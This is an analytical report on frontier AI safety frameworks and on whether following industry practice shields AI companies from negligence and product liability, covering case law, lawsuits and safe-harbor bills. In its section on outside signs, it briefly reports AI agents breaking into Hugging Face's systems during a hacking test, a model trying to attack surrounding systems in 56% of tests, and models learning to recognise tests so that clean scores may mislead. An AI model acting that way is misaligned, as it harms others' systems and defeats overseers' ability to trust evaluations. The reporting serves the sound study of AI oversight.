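# Industry-standard safety practices at AI companies: risk reduction or protection from blame

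## What is being judged, and what would tell the two explanations apart

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it does if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

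At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in AGORA). They promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in France, and to hold back a model altogether if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

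The twelve documents have much in common. Companies that settle on the same precautions may have learned what works, and they may also have noticed that it is hard to blame a company for doing what every other company does.

### One model, from test to release

A hypothetical company is about to finish a new model called Larch. This example follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) because it lays out the steps in a clear order.

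The work starts before Larch exists, when staff ask how a model could lead to severe harm and what it would need to be able to do, at a minimum, in each case. That minimum becomes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For instance, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it.

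The testers then try to get the most out of Larch by giving it tools and extra computing time, because users with bad intentions will do the same. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which the company sets low enough that the tests should trigger an alert before Larch's successors can reach the dangerous level between one round of testing and the next. Google runs the full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning.

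Larch sets off the alert, so experts assess how close the model is to the real threshold. If it is still far off, the company may simply move the alert. If they conclude that Larch has crossed the threshold, Google's framework calls for two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can remove the company's built-in protections. Deployment measures apply to the model as customers use it: training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for misuse, verifying users, and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the refusals.

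The company tests these safeguards and writes an assessment of the remaining risk. For a model this dangerous, it adds a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Developers adapted safety cases from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. An internal body reviews these documents and decides whether to release the model. Google describes that body only as "the appropriate governance function". At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company holds Larch back until the decision-makers are satisfied, then releases it and continues the monitoring.

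Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "acceptable". Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it considers, among other things, what other companies' models can already do. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review by an international group of experts, found that developers lack clear methods for defining how much risk is acceptable. Often the threshold is implicit in what the company chooses to do about a model. METR also found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in only eight.

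On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release by several weeks, strengthened its safeguards, and then judged them sufficient for a release in which only a small group of testers would at first have the advanced hacking abilities. It had said in August that it would bring in government agencies and safety organizations to test the model, but OpenAI,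 which wanted to release Astra, also set the threshold and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### Negligence, custom and imitation

People hurt by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence, which means taking less care than the law requires. The usual standard is reasonable care, meaning what a sensible person or firm would have done in the same position, given how likely and how bad the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. Courts decide what this requires case by case, partly by looking at custom, or what firms in the industry ordinarily do. Following custom helps a company show that it took reasonable care, and doing less counts against it. Custom doesn't settle the question, though, because a whole industry can be careless, as an American court recognized in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios.

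Cover is the protection from liability or blame that a person or firm gains by doing what others do. It also matters outside the courtroom, where the manager who approved Larch can tell the board or a newspaper that any serious company would have released it.

Sociologists have also studied this behavior. They use the word isomorphism for the process by which organizations in one field come to resemble each other. In a 1983 paper, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell traced it to pressure from governments and other powerful parties, to imitation when nobody is sure what works, and to professionals who carry the same habits from one employer to the next. Any of these can lead an organization to copy a practice without knowing whether it does any good. All three are common in the AI industry. For example, governments announced the Seoul promise, and METR's *Published company policies* offers companies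 example drafts of a framework.

A company may also copy a policy without following it. This gap between formal policy and daily practice is called decoupling. In a mild example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy in October 2024 and found several lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists them on its page of policy updates. One round of tests finished three days late, for example, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the danger was minimal. The weak tests matter more than the short delay, because testers who do not draw out an ability can miss a threshold. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, on the ground that rushed testing is worse testing. That may well be right, but it shows that a company can close such a gap by loosening its policy to match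 its practice.

### Two explanations for the same documents

According to the risk-reduction explanation, companies copy each other's safeguards because the safeguards work, and because a shared practice keeps a careful company from losing sales to less careful rivals. Suppose a safeguard costs a company *c* and prevents harm that the company values at *b*. If its rivals do without the safeguard, the company also loses *s* in sales to them. It will adopt the safeguard alone only if *b* > *c* + *s*. Once everyone adopts it, the lost sales disappear and *b* > *c* is enough. With a cost of $10 million, lost sales of $30 million and a benefit of $25 million, a company would lose $15 million by adopting the safeguard alone, but each company would gain $15 million if all of them adopted it.

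Anthropic makes this argument about pausing. If one developer paused to put protections in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Google similarly argues that securing one company's model weights does little for the public if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another company.

In the cover explanation, a company adopts a safeguard for protection from lawsuits and blame, and the size of that gain depends on how many rivals have the safeguard, whatever the value of *b*. The gain is large when everyone else has it, because going without would be dangerous for the company, and small when nobody else does. Such a company will adopt a useless precaution that is common and pass over a useful one that is rare. This doesn't require cynicism, since a cautious lawyer and an honest engineer may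 both find "what the others do" the most defensible answer where the science is unsettled. The explanation also fits the fact that the frameworks spread before anyone could show how much they achieve. Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that the overall effectiveness of current measures remained uncertain.

Both explanations predict that companies will have similar frameworks and want their rivals to join in. For example, Google writes that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. Either a sincere company or one preparing an excuse could have written that.

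### Why motive settles little, and what to look at instead

Knowing what the companies really want would not help much in judging their safety practices, even if someone could find out. A filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes blocks the same requests whether the chief executive ordered it out of concern for the public or because the lawyers insisted. A poor test is still poor when the people running it care a great deal about safety. People within a company also have different reasons for what they do, so one practice can easily serve both to reduce risk and to protect the company from blame.

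Motive does matter for predicting what a company will do when reducing risk and avoiding blame require different actions. This happens when new evidence shows that the common practice is too weak, or when rivals drop a safeguard that still does some good. In both cases, a company seeking protection from blame does what its rivals do. Outsiders can at least partly observe five differences in conduct, and these bear more directly on what a company will do than anyone's intentions.

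- **Whether the company bears costs that its peers do not.** Cover is cheapest in the middle of the pack, so a company that pays for more than its rivals do is probably buying something else. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks in 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. Those are real costs. But OpenAI took them on after its own AI agents, during a hacking test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it had its own mess to clean up. This sign also works better in one direction than in the other. A company that refuses to pay alone may be after cover, or it may be stuck in exactly the competitive trap that the risk-reduction explanation describes.

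- **Whether the practice changes with evidence or only with peers.** In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their own testing could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. That looks like a response to evidence, although all three moved in the same year and none had to stand alone for long. Google also reserves the option of weaker security for a model if others of similar ability are publicly available with less protection. There is sense in that, since guarding what a thief can get elsewhere gains little, but it is a change that follows the peers.

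- **Whether outsiders can check it.** Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review about once a year, which will cover whether the company followed its procedures and leave aside whether the outcomes were good. Such a review can expose decoupling. It also produces just the kind of paper trail that a company would want in court. Anthropic must also get a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the public version leaves out a significant amount. Otherwise an outside review of the report is compulsory only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, asks for one, and the results of that review may stay private.

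- **Whether breaking it has consequences.** The Seoul text contains no penalty, and six of the sixteen original signers were still missing from METR's list in December 2025, ten months after the summit in France. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade itself on them openly. California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which changes the stakes of writing one.

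- **Whether harm or measured risk falls.** This would count for most, and it is the hardest to observe. Catastrophes are too rare to count, which leaves test scores. OpenAI built a test to tempt models into attacking the systems around them when they should have been working on an assigned task. Its older model GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On its face that is a large fall in risk. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a clean score can come from a safer model or from one that recognized the trap.

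## Estimating how far following the industry protects a company in court

When an injured person sues an AI company for negligence, the company will probably argue that it did what its competitors do. How much that defense helps in an American court depends on the kind of claim, who the defendant is, and what the company had promised.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the ports of the Northeast, each pulling three barges of coal. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on that stretch of coast, around midnight on March 8. By noon the next day both were in a gale off New Jersey, and later that day the last barge in each line was in trouble. The two barges sank on March 10, after the tugs had rescued their crews.

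Four other tugs with similar loads had left Virginia on the same afternoon and taken shelter at the breakwater. The three captains of these tugs who testified had all heard a weather forecast by radio. The government broadcast these forecasts from Arlington twice a day. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but these belonged to the captains and did not work properly. Both captains admitted at trial that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts.

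In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, held the tugs' owner liable because its tugs did not meet the custom of the trade. He cited a captain's testimony that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios and found the practice almost universal.

Judge Learned Hand heard the appeal and reached the same result on different grounds. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he found no general custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. The owner could therefore argue that it had done what most owners did, and no statute required a receiver on such a tug. Hand rejected the defense because a good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it brought warnings that a crew could get in no other way. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges also had little power to maneuver once a storm arrived.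 Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that courts ultimately decide what care requires, and that some precautions matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Hand did not need that last remark to decide the case, though it is what lawyers remember. Some tugs had radios, and he thought it enough that some people in the business had seen the need for them. This narrower reasoning is a problem for an AI company that relies on the average practice of its industry, because a plaintiff can point to even a single rival that has adopted a cheap safeguard that works. If no rival has adopted the safeguard, the plaintiff must show from the costs and dangers alone that the company should have had it.

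### Hand's formula and a safeguard that no rival uses

Fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand described how to weigh those costs and dangers. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

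To decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame, Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. Hand put no figures into the formula, but concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours because tugs were constantly shifting barges in and out of the busy wartime harbor.

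Many precautions lower a risk without removing it, and for these *P* is the drop in probability. Suppose the maker of Larch, the hypothetical model from the previous section, could spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million. Because the safeguard costs less than the $100 million of expected harm it would prevent, the company would be negligent under Hand's formula if it left the safeguard out, even if no rival used it. If acting alone also cost the company $30 million in sales, the total burden would be $50 million, still only half the benefit.

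The safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.2 in 10,000. If it lowers the chance by 0.1 in 10,000, it saves only $10 million a year, and a company can reasonably do without it. This arithmetic is easy because the figures are invented, but nobody can measure the risk from an AI model that finely. Jurors who cannot settle on a value for *P* will look for something more concrete, and the obvious choice is what other companies do. Hand left some room for this when he declined to decide whether a barge needed an attendant at night and suggested that the harbor's custom might properly control the answer.

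A company can also save money by being plainly negligent about a catastrophic risk, because it may owe more than it can be made to pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the threat of damages cannot deter a company from causing harms larger than its own resources. If the maker of Larch is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 then saves the company $10 million a year in expected damages, half of what the safeguard costs. The company would have to be worth $200 billion for the threat of damages alone to justify the expense, even assuming it would lose every such case.

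### Why doctors get more deference

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule about custom. In a malpractice suit, the standard of care is largely what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, and expert witnesses usually have to explain that standard to the jury. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) links this deference to two facts. Judges and jurors lack the knowledge to second-guess medical decisions, and licensing authorities can punish doctors for bad practice even when no patient sues.

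AI developers could make the first argument for themselves, since few jurors can judge how a company should train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Hurwitz and Lu describe a comparable problem with the medical device representatives who advise surgeons during operations. These representatives have no medical license, so it is hard to justify judging them as doctors. It is also hard to justify having a lay jury judge them by ordinary standards, because they are there to supply knowledge of the device that the surgeon lacks.

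The licensing argument doesn't apply to AI engineers, who do not belong to a licensed profession that could expel them for releasing a dangerous model. Custom also carries weight because it reflects long experience, and the first frontier safety framework dates only from 2023. Hurwitz and Lu found nothing much like medical deference in the cases they read on technical standards, and they suggest that courts may be less willing to presume that AI companies' practices are reasonable. An AI company would probably fail if it asked a court for the deference given to hospitals.

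Even in medicine, lawsuits changed what doctors did. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated the medical use of X-rays in 1895, and many cautious doctors at first thought them more of a toy than a tool. By 1897, courts had begun to accept X-ray pictures as evidence. Surgeons were soon advised to have an X-ray taken in every obscure or difficult case, "even if it is done chiefly with the view to his own protection." The practice became standard, partly because the pictures were so valuable in court.

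That is openly a precaution against legal blame, and many patients must have benefited from it, because the picture showed surgeons something about the injury that they could act on. Tests ordered for legal reasons can also be wasteful or harmful, which is the complaint behind the phrase "defensive medicine".

### What courts do with industry standards

To learn how this works outside medicine, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for court opinions that discuss industry or technical standards in connection with liability, and selected 107 by hand. They use "standard" broadly, for anything from a government regulation to a company's internal policy. They summarized the cases and prepared detailed outlines, then used ChatGPT to look for further patterns in this material and write a first draft of the article's two main parts, which they revised.

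The central finding is that complying with a standard is almost never enough to win a case, and failing to comply is rarely enough to lose one. Courts treat a standard as one piece of evidence and weigh it with the rest.

The sample is too small and mixed to turn "almost never" into a percentage. It combines states with different rules and contains only reported opinions, so it leaves out the many disputes that settle. The drafting method is also a reason for some caution, as one footnote merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into a single Michigan decision. The main finding is more reliable than the details because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and the standard legal reference works.

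Hurwitz and Lu sort the cases mainly by what each side wants a standard to prove, and this sorting is more useful than their headline result. Five of these uses follow, each with an invented AI counterpart.

| What the standard is meant to prove | What happened in court | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| That a company did or did not take reasonable care | A federal court in Georgia let jurors consider international standards as one factor among several (2022) | A company shows that it ran the same tests for dangerous abilities as its rivals |
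| That a safer design was possible | An appeals court let a plaintiff rely on a standard that came out after the defendant made the product (2008) | A plaintiff uses a rival's newer safeguard to show that the defendant could have built one |
| What the industry knew at the time | Mississippi's highest court held that a 1975 standard could not, by itself, prove what was widely known in 1974 (2002) | A framework from 2026 does little to prove what developers knew in 2025 |
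| That a company misled its customers | A federal court in Maryland allowed testimony that a company had promoted its compliance with a standard without testing for it (2023) | A company advertises its framework and skips the tests |
| That a company does or does not deserve punishment | A federal court in Georgia rejected punitive damages against a forklift maker that had met the relevant standards (2015) | A company argues that it followed accepted practice and cannot have been reckless |

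A standard also has to apply to the defendant. Some courts have excluded workplace safety rules from suits against manufacturers because those rules bind employers. AI companies will have similar arguments, since one firm may train a model, another may build an app on it, and a third may offer the app to the public. Each can argue that a given standard was meant for one of the others.

Many of these disputes are about what the jury may hear, especially which expert witnesses may testify. An expert who can tie an opinion to a recognized standard, and explain why it applies, is harder to exclude than one who offers only a personal view. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect AI standards to matter first as support for experts. If they are right, the frameworks that companies have already published will influence trials well before any judge rules that following them is enough, and experts will discuss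 the companies' conduct partly in terms the companies wrote.

### Defective products, broken laws and punitive damages

Negligence concerns how a company behaved, while product liability concerns what it sold. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. In a design case, the plaintiff may argue that the product was less safe than a consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its usefulness. Some courts also ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Some product liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if it was careful.

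Under strict liability, a manufacturer's care is irrelevant, and so is evidence that its competitors took the same care. Pennsylvania's highest court confirmed in 2023 that a manufacturer may not use its compliance with industry standards to show that a design was safe enough. California allows evidence of industry custom for narrower purposes, such as showing whether another design was feasible and what it would have cost. In a strict liability case, an AI company that copied its rivals' safeguards could therefore present evidence about them to a California jury for those limited purposes, but not to a Pennsylvania jury.

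It is still unclear how often courts will treat AI models as products. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. A company that runs its model on its own servers and updates it constantly will argue that it provides a service. People hurt by the model will answer that they used it like any other consumer product.

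Breaking a law can hurt a company's defense much more than ignoring a custom. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a company that violates a safety law has failed to take reasonable care if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Driving at night without headlights is a classic example. The violation must also be logically connected to the carelessness. In 1926 New York's highest court ruled that a patient could not prove negligence just by showing that the person who treated her had no medical license.

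The 1926 ruling bears on a new lawsuit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. The ruling does not bind a California court, but under its reasoning the missing license would not be enough. The parents would have to show that something was wrong with the schedule or with the way OpenAI let its model give such advice.

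Breaking a safety law hurts a company in court more than obeying it helps. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, says a product is defective if it violates a safety regulation aimed at the risk in question. If the product complies, the jury may take that into account and still find a defect. A legislature can give companies firmer protection by granting them a safe harbor, but courts seldom infer one. The promises companies made in Seoul are not laws, so breaking one would not be negligence per se.

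Following industry practice protects a company most against punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. It is hard to prove that a company consciously ignored a danger when it took the precautions its industry recommends, and courts generally refuse punitive damages in such cases. But according to Hurwitz and Lu, some courts have let a company's failure to adopt known private safety guidance count in favor of punitive damages. An AI company that took the same precautions as its rivals might still have to compensate victims but avoid punitive damages, which could be the larger sum.

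### Tesla, Character.AI and OpenAI in court

Punitive damages were by far the larger part of the award in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a man in Florida was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend.

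Before the trial, Tesla asked to tell the jury about SAE J3016, an engineering society's scale of driving automation. Tesla wanted to show that its system was "level 2", which means the driver has to supervise it at all times. The plaintiffs objected that this would prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed the evidence. In August 2025, the jury still put 33% of the blame on Tesla. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

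The court admitted Tesla's standard, J3016, into evidence, but Tesla still lost. J3016 sorts systems into levels without specifying how safe any of them must be, so the verdict is a poor test of how much genuine compliance would have protected the company. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, about $129 million. They argued mainly that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

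*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a wrongful-death suit about a minor's relationship with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. The plaintiff argued that the company should have foreseen the harm and designed in more protection. In May 2025 a federal judge let the key claims go ahead and refused, at that stage, to treat everything the chatbot produced as protected speech. By January 2026 the parties had settled on undisclosed terms, and the company had settled related suits as well. The litigation therefore ended without a ruling on how much care the maker of a companion chatbot owes to a teenager.

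Other defendants also settle, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one such agreement in September. Hurwitz and Lu observe that early settlements may slow the growth of precedent while still pushing companies to change their practices. A company that adds a safeguard after a lawsuit doesn't necessarily admit earlier carelessness, because courts limit how plaintiffs can use later improvements. But the improvement may help a plaintiff show that the safeguard was feasible all along.

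The newer suits against OpenAI have not reached the question of industry practice. One concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

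No court has yet accepted these motions and allegations. If OpenAI persuades the Florida court that it owed no duty to the victims, the suit will fail whether its safeguards were better or worse than its competitors'. Matching industry practice helps a company only if it has lost the argument about duty.

### When a company's own promises count against it

A company can also fall short of its own standard. Suppose the maker of Larch promises that outside experts will test every new version, while its rivals promise only to test "as appropriate". The maker then skips the outside test for one version, and a criminal uses that version to cause harm. The company may still have tested more than any rival, but it is the only one that broke a written promise.

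Courts treat a company's internal policies as relevant but not decisive. Departing from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence if doing so increased the danger. However, a promise to follow a practice rarely creates a new legal duty by itself. In a case about genetically modified corn, for example, a federal court rejected the argument that Syngenta had taken on a duty by agreeing to follow an industry policy, though the plaintiffs had lost only money. According to Hurwitz and Lu, plaintiffs who make this argument typically have to show that someone relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the risk.

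That leaves the company with some legal exposure, but it is limited. A member of the public who has never heard of Larch's testing policy can hardly claim to have relied on it. Customers have a stronger case if the company used its safety record to sell to them, because they can argue that it misled them, but even they may have trouble suing as a group. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a federal appeals court dismantled a class action by consumers who accused Tesla of misleading them about what its cars could do without a driver.

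A framework can also weaken a company's defense by showing that it foresaw the danger. Companies are often not liable for a criminal's misuse of their product if they could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that this defense becomes harder when AI companies acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. A company that lists biological weapons among the risks of its models will struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen such a use. Leaving the risk out would not help much, though, because outside experts and competitors have published the same warning.

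The easiest response for a company's lawyers is to promise less, or to promise it vaguely. Anthropic describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments", which is wording that a lawyer worried about this would suggest, though an engineer might also want it in a field where the best test changes every few months.

### Whether the law is strong enough to make companies alike

A company that falls below industry practice is worse off in court. Matching industry practice helps but doesn't guarantee protection, and promising more can create some new legal risk. Whether this pushes companies toward the same practices depends on how much the legal risk differs among these three choices.

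Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. Suppose also that its maker would lose the resulting lawsuit 80% of the time if it had fewer safeguards than its rivals, 40% of the time if it had the same ones, and 35% of the time if it had more. The company's expected liability is then $8 million a year with fewer safeguards, $4 million with the same ones, and $3.5 million with more. It would pay up to $4 million a year to match its rivals, even if the added safeguard did nothing to reduce harm. It would pay only up to $500,000 a year to exceed them with another useless safeguard.

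An extra safeguard is worth more to the company if it also halves the chance of harm. The company's expected bill then falls from $4 million to $1.75 million, a saving of $2.25 million, while the public as a whole is better off by $5 million. A safeguard that costs $3 million would therefore be worth having, and leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's formula, but the company would lose money by adopting it. With these figures, liability pushes companies toward the common practice but gives them too little reason to go beyond it.

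The result depends heavily on the first gap, between 80% and 40%. Van der Merwe and colleagues support a wide gap, because they describe failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu find that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself, which suggests a narrower gap. If a company below its rivals lost only 50% of the time, catching up would be worth $1 million a year instead of $4 million, and the incentive to match common practice in particular would be much weaker. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers.

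All the figures shrink further when victims cannot sue successfully. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that a criminal used AI to get it, let alone which company's model. Most claims settle, and a final judgment can take years. In the largest catastrophes, a company can lose no more than its total resources. But following the industry also gives a company some protection from punitive damages and bad publicity, which the figures leave out. A cautious general counsel may also act on a remote danger that an economist would ignore.

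The industry's behavior does not suggest an overwhelming pressure to conform. In December 2025 METR still found some frameworks without capability thresholds, and some of the Seoul signers were missing from its list. A plaintiff's lawyer could easily find that these companies had done less than their peers. Some of them may have had less to fear because their models were less capable, but if liability alone were making companies adopt similar practices, more of those lagging behind should have caught up. Negligence law probably adds to the pressure from governments, staff and competitors, but it is too slow and uncertain to explain by itself why the frameworks are so similar.

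## Checking whether statutes turn common practice into a legal shield

Courts treat industry practice as evidence and let a jury weigh it. A legislature can go further and create a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. If the leading AI companies already meet those conditions, the statute turns their common practice into a legal shield.

A reader can check a law or bill for this effect by asking what the company must do, who judges whether it did that well enough, and what protection it gets in return. The judge is easier to miss than the protection, because words like "immune" stand out. A law that protects any company with a published safety plan can look much like one that protects only companies whose plans an outside expert has found adequate, but the first requires much less of companies.

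### Immunity in exchange for publication

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, would limit AI developers' liability when licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. If a doctor asked the hypothetical model Larch for a drug dose and the answer was ten times too high, the patient could still sue the doctor. Larch's maker would be immune if it had published certain documents before releasing the model and had not acted recklessly or with willful misconduct.

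The documents include the instructions that shape how the model behaves, a guide to its known failures, and a model card, which describes its training data, tests, limits and safeguards. Under the bill's definition, the model card must describe these "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers" and follow industry standards. The developer has 30 days to update the documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new kind of failure. It loses its immunity if missing that deadline causes harm.

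The comparison with peers covers only how a company describes its safeguards, so a company with poor safeguards could qualify by describing them as carefully as its rivals describe good ones. The bill doesn't specify which peers count. If a court chose the most rigorous competitor, every company would have a reason to keep up with the leader. If it chose the typical competitor, five companies that each described their testing in one vague paragraph could all qualify. No agency would approve the model card in advance, so a judge would have to decide which peers count after someone had been hurt.

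Better disclosure would still help, since a doctor who knows where Larch tends to fail can double-check its answers in those areas. The immunity is also narrow. It would not apply if the patient had asked Larch directly, or if a terrorist had used Larch to make a weapon, so the bill has little to do with the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks address. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

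Illinois lawmakers considered a bill about those severe risks. According to the official synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from biological or nuclear weapons, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

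The bill set requirements for these documents but included no means of enforcing them. A developer would also count as meeting the requirements if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Most leading developers had already published a framework or signed the European code of practice, so they could probably have qualified for the legal shield by doing little more than they already were.

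The shield's value depends on the difference between negligence and recklessness, which roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious danger. In the earlier example, Larch's maker was negligent when it left out a $20 million safeguard. If it had honestly misjudged the risk, it was probably not reckless, and SB 3444 would have freed it from liability for the catastrophe. The bill also had an odd threshold, under which a careless developer could owe damages if its model injured 99 people but would owe nothing if the same carelessness injured 100.

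OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them. A better argument for such a safe harbor is that it would remove a company's legal reason to keep quiet about the dangers it foresees. But a legislature could protect companies from having their warnings used against them and still hold them liable for handling those dangers carelessly.

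Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That exaggerates a little, since reckless companies would have remained liable. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, called the approach "pretty indefensible." He has helped lawmakers write bills that would increase developers' liability.

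SB 3444 went to the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee in February 2026. In April, the experts Munis interviewed thought it was unlikely to pass. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier AI law in July. Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported SB 315.

### A certificate from a private panel

In 2025, California's legislature considered a bill that would have made the legal shield harder to get. Under an early version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, the state's attorney general would have designated private expert panels to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models could have used it to defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage.

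Under this approach, an outside panel would have decided whether a company's safeguards were good enough. A strict panel could have required a safeguard that no company had yet adopted, which neither publication nor comparison with peers would do. A lax panel could have certified whatever most companies were doing, making common practice a legal shield. Developers could have chosen their panel and probably would have paid it, so a panel could have attracted business by requiring less. The attorney general could have revoked a bad panel's designation, but perhaps only after its certificates had protected several companies in court.

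The legislature passed a different bill that year, SB 53, which offers no such defense. Private certification has since come up again, this time in Congress.

### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices."

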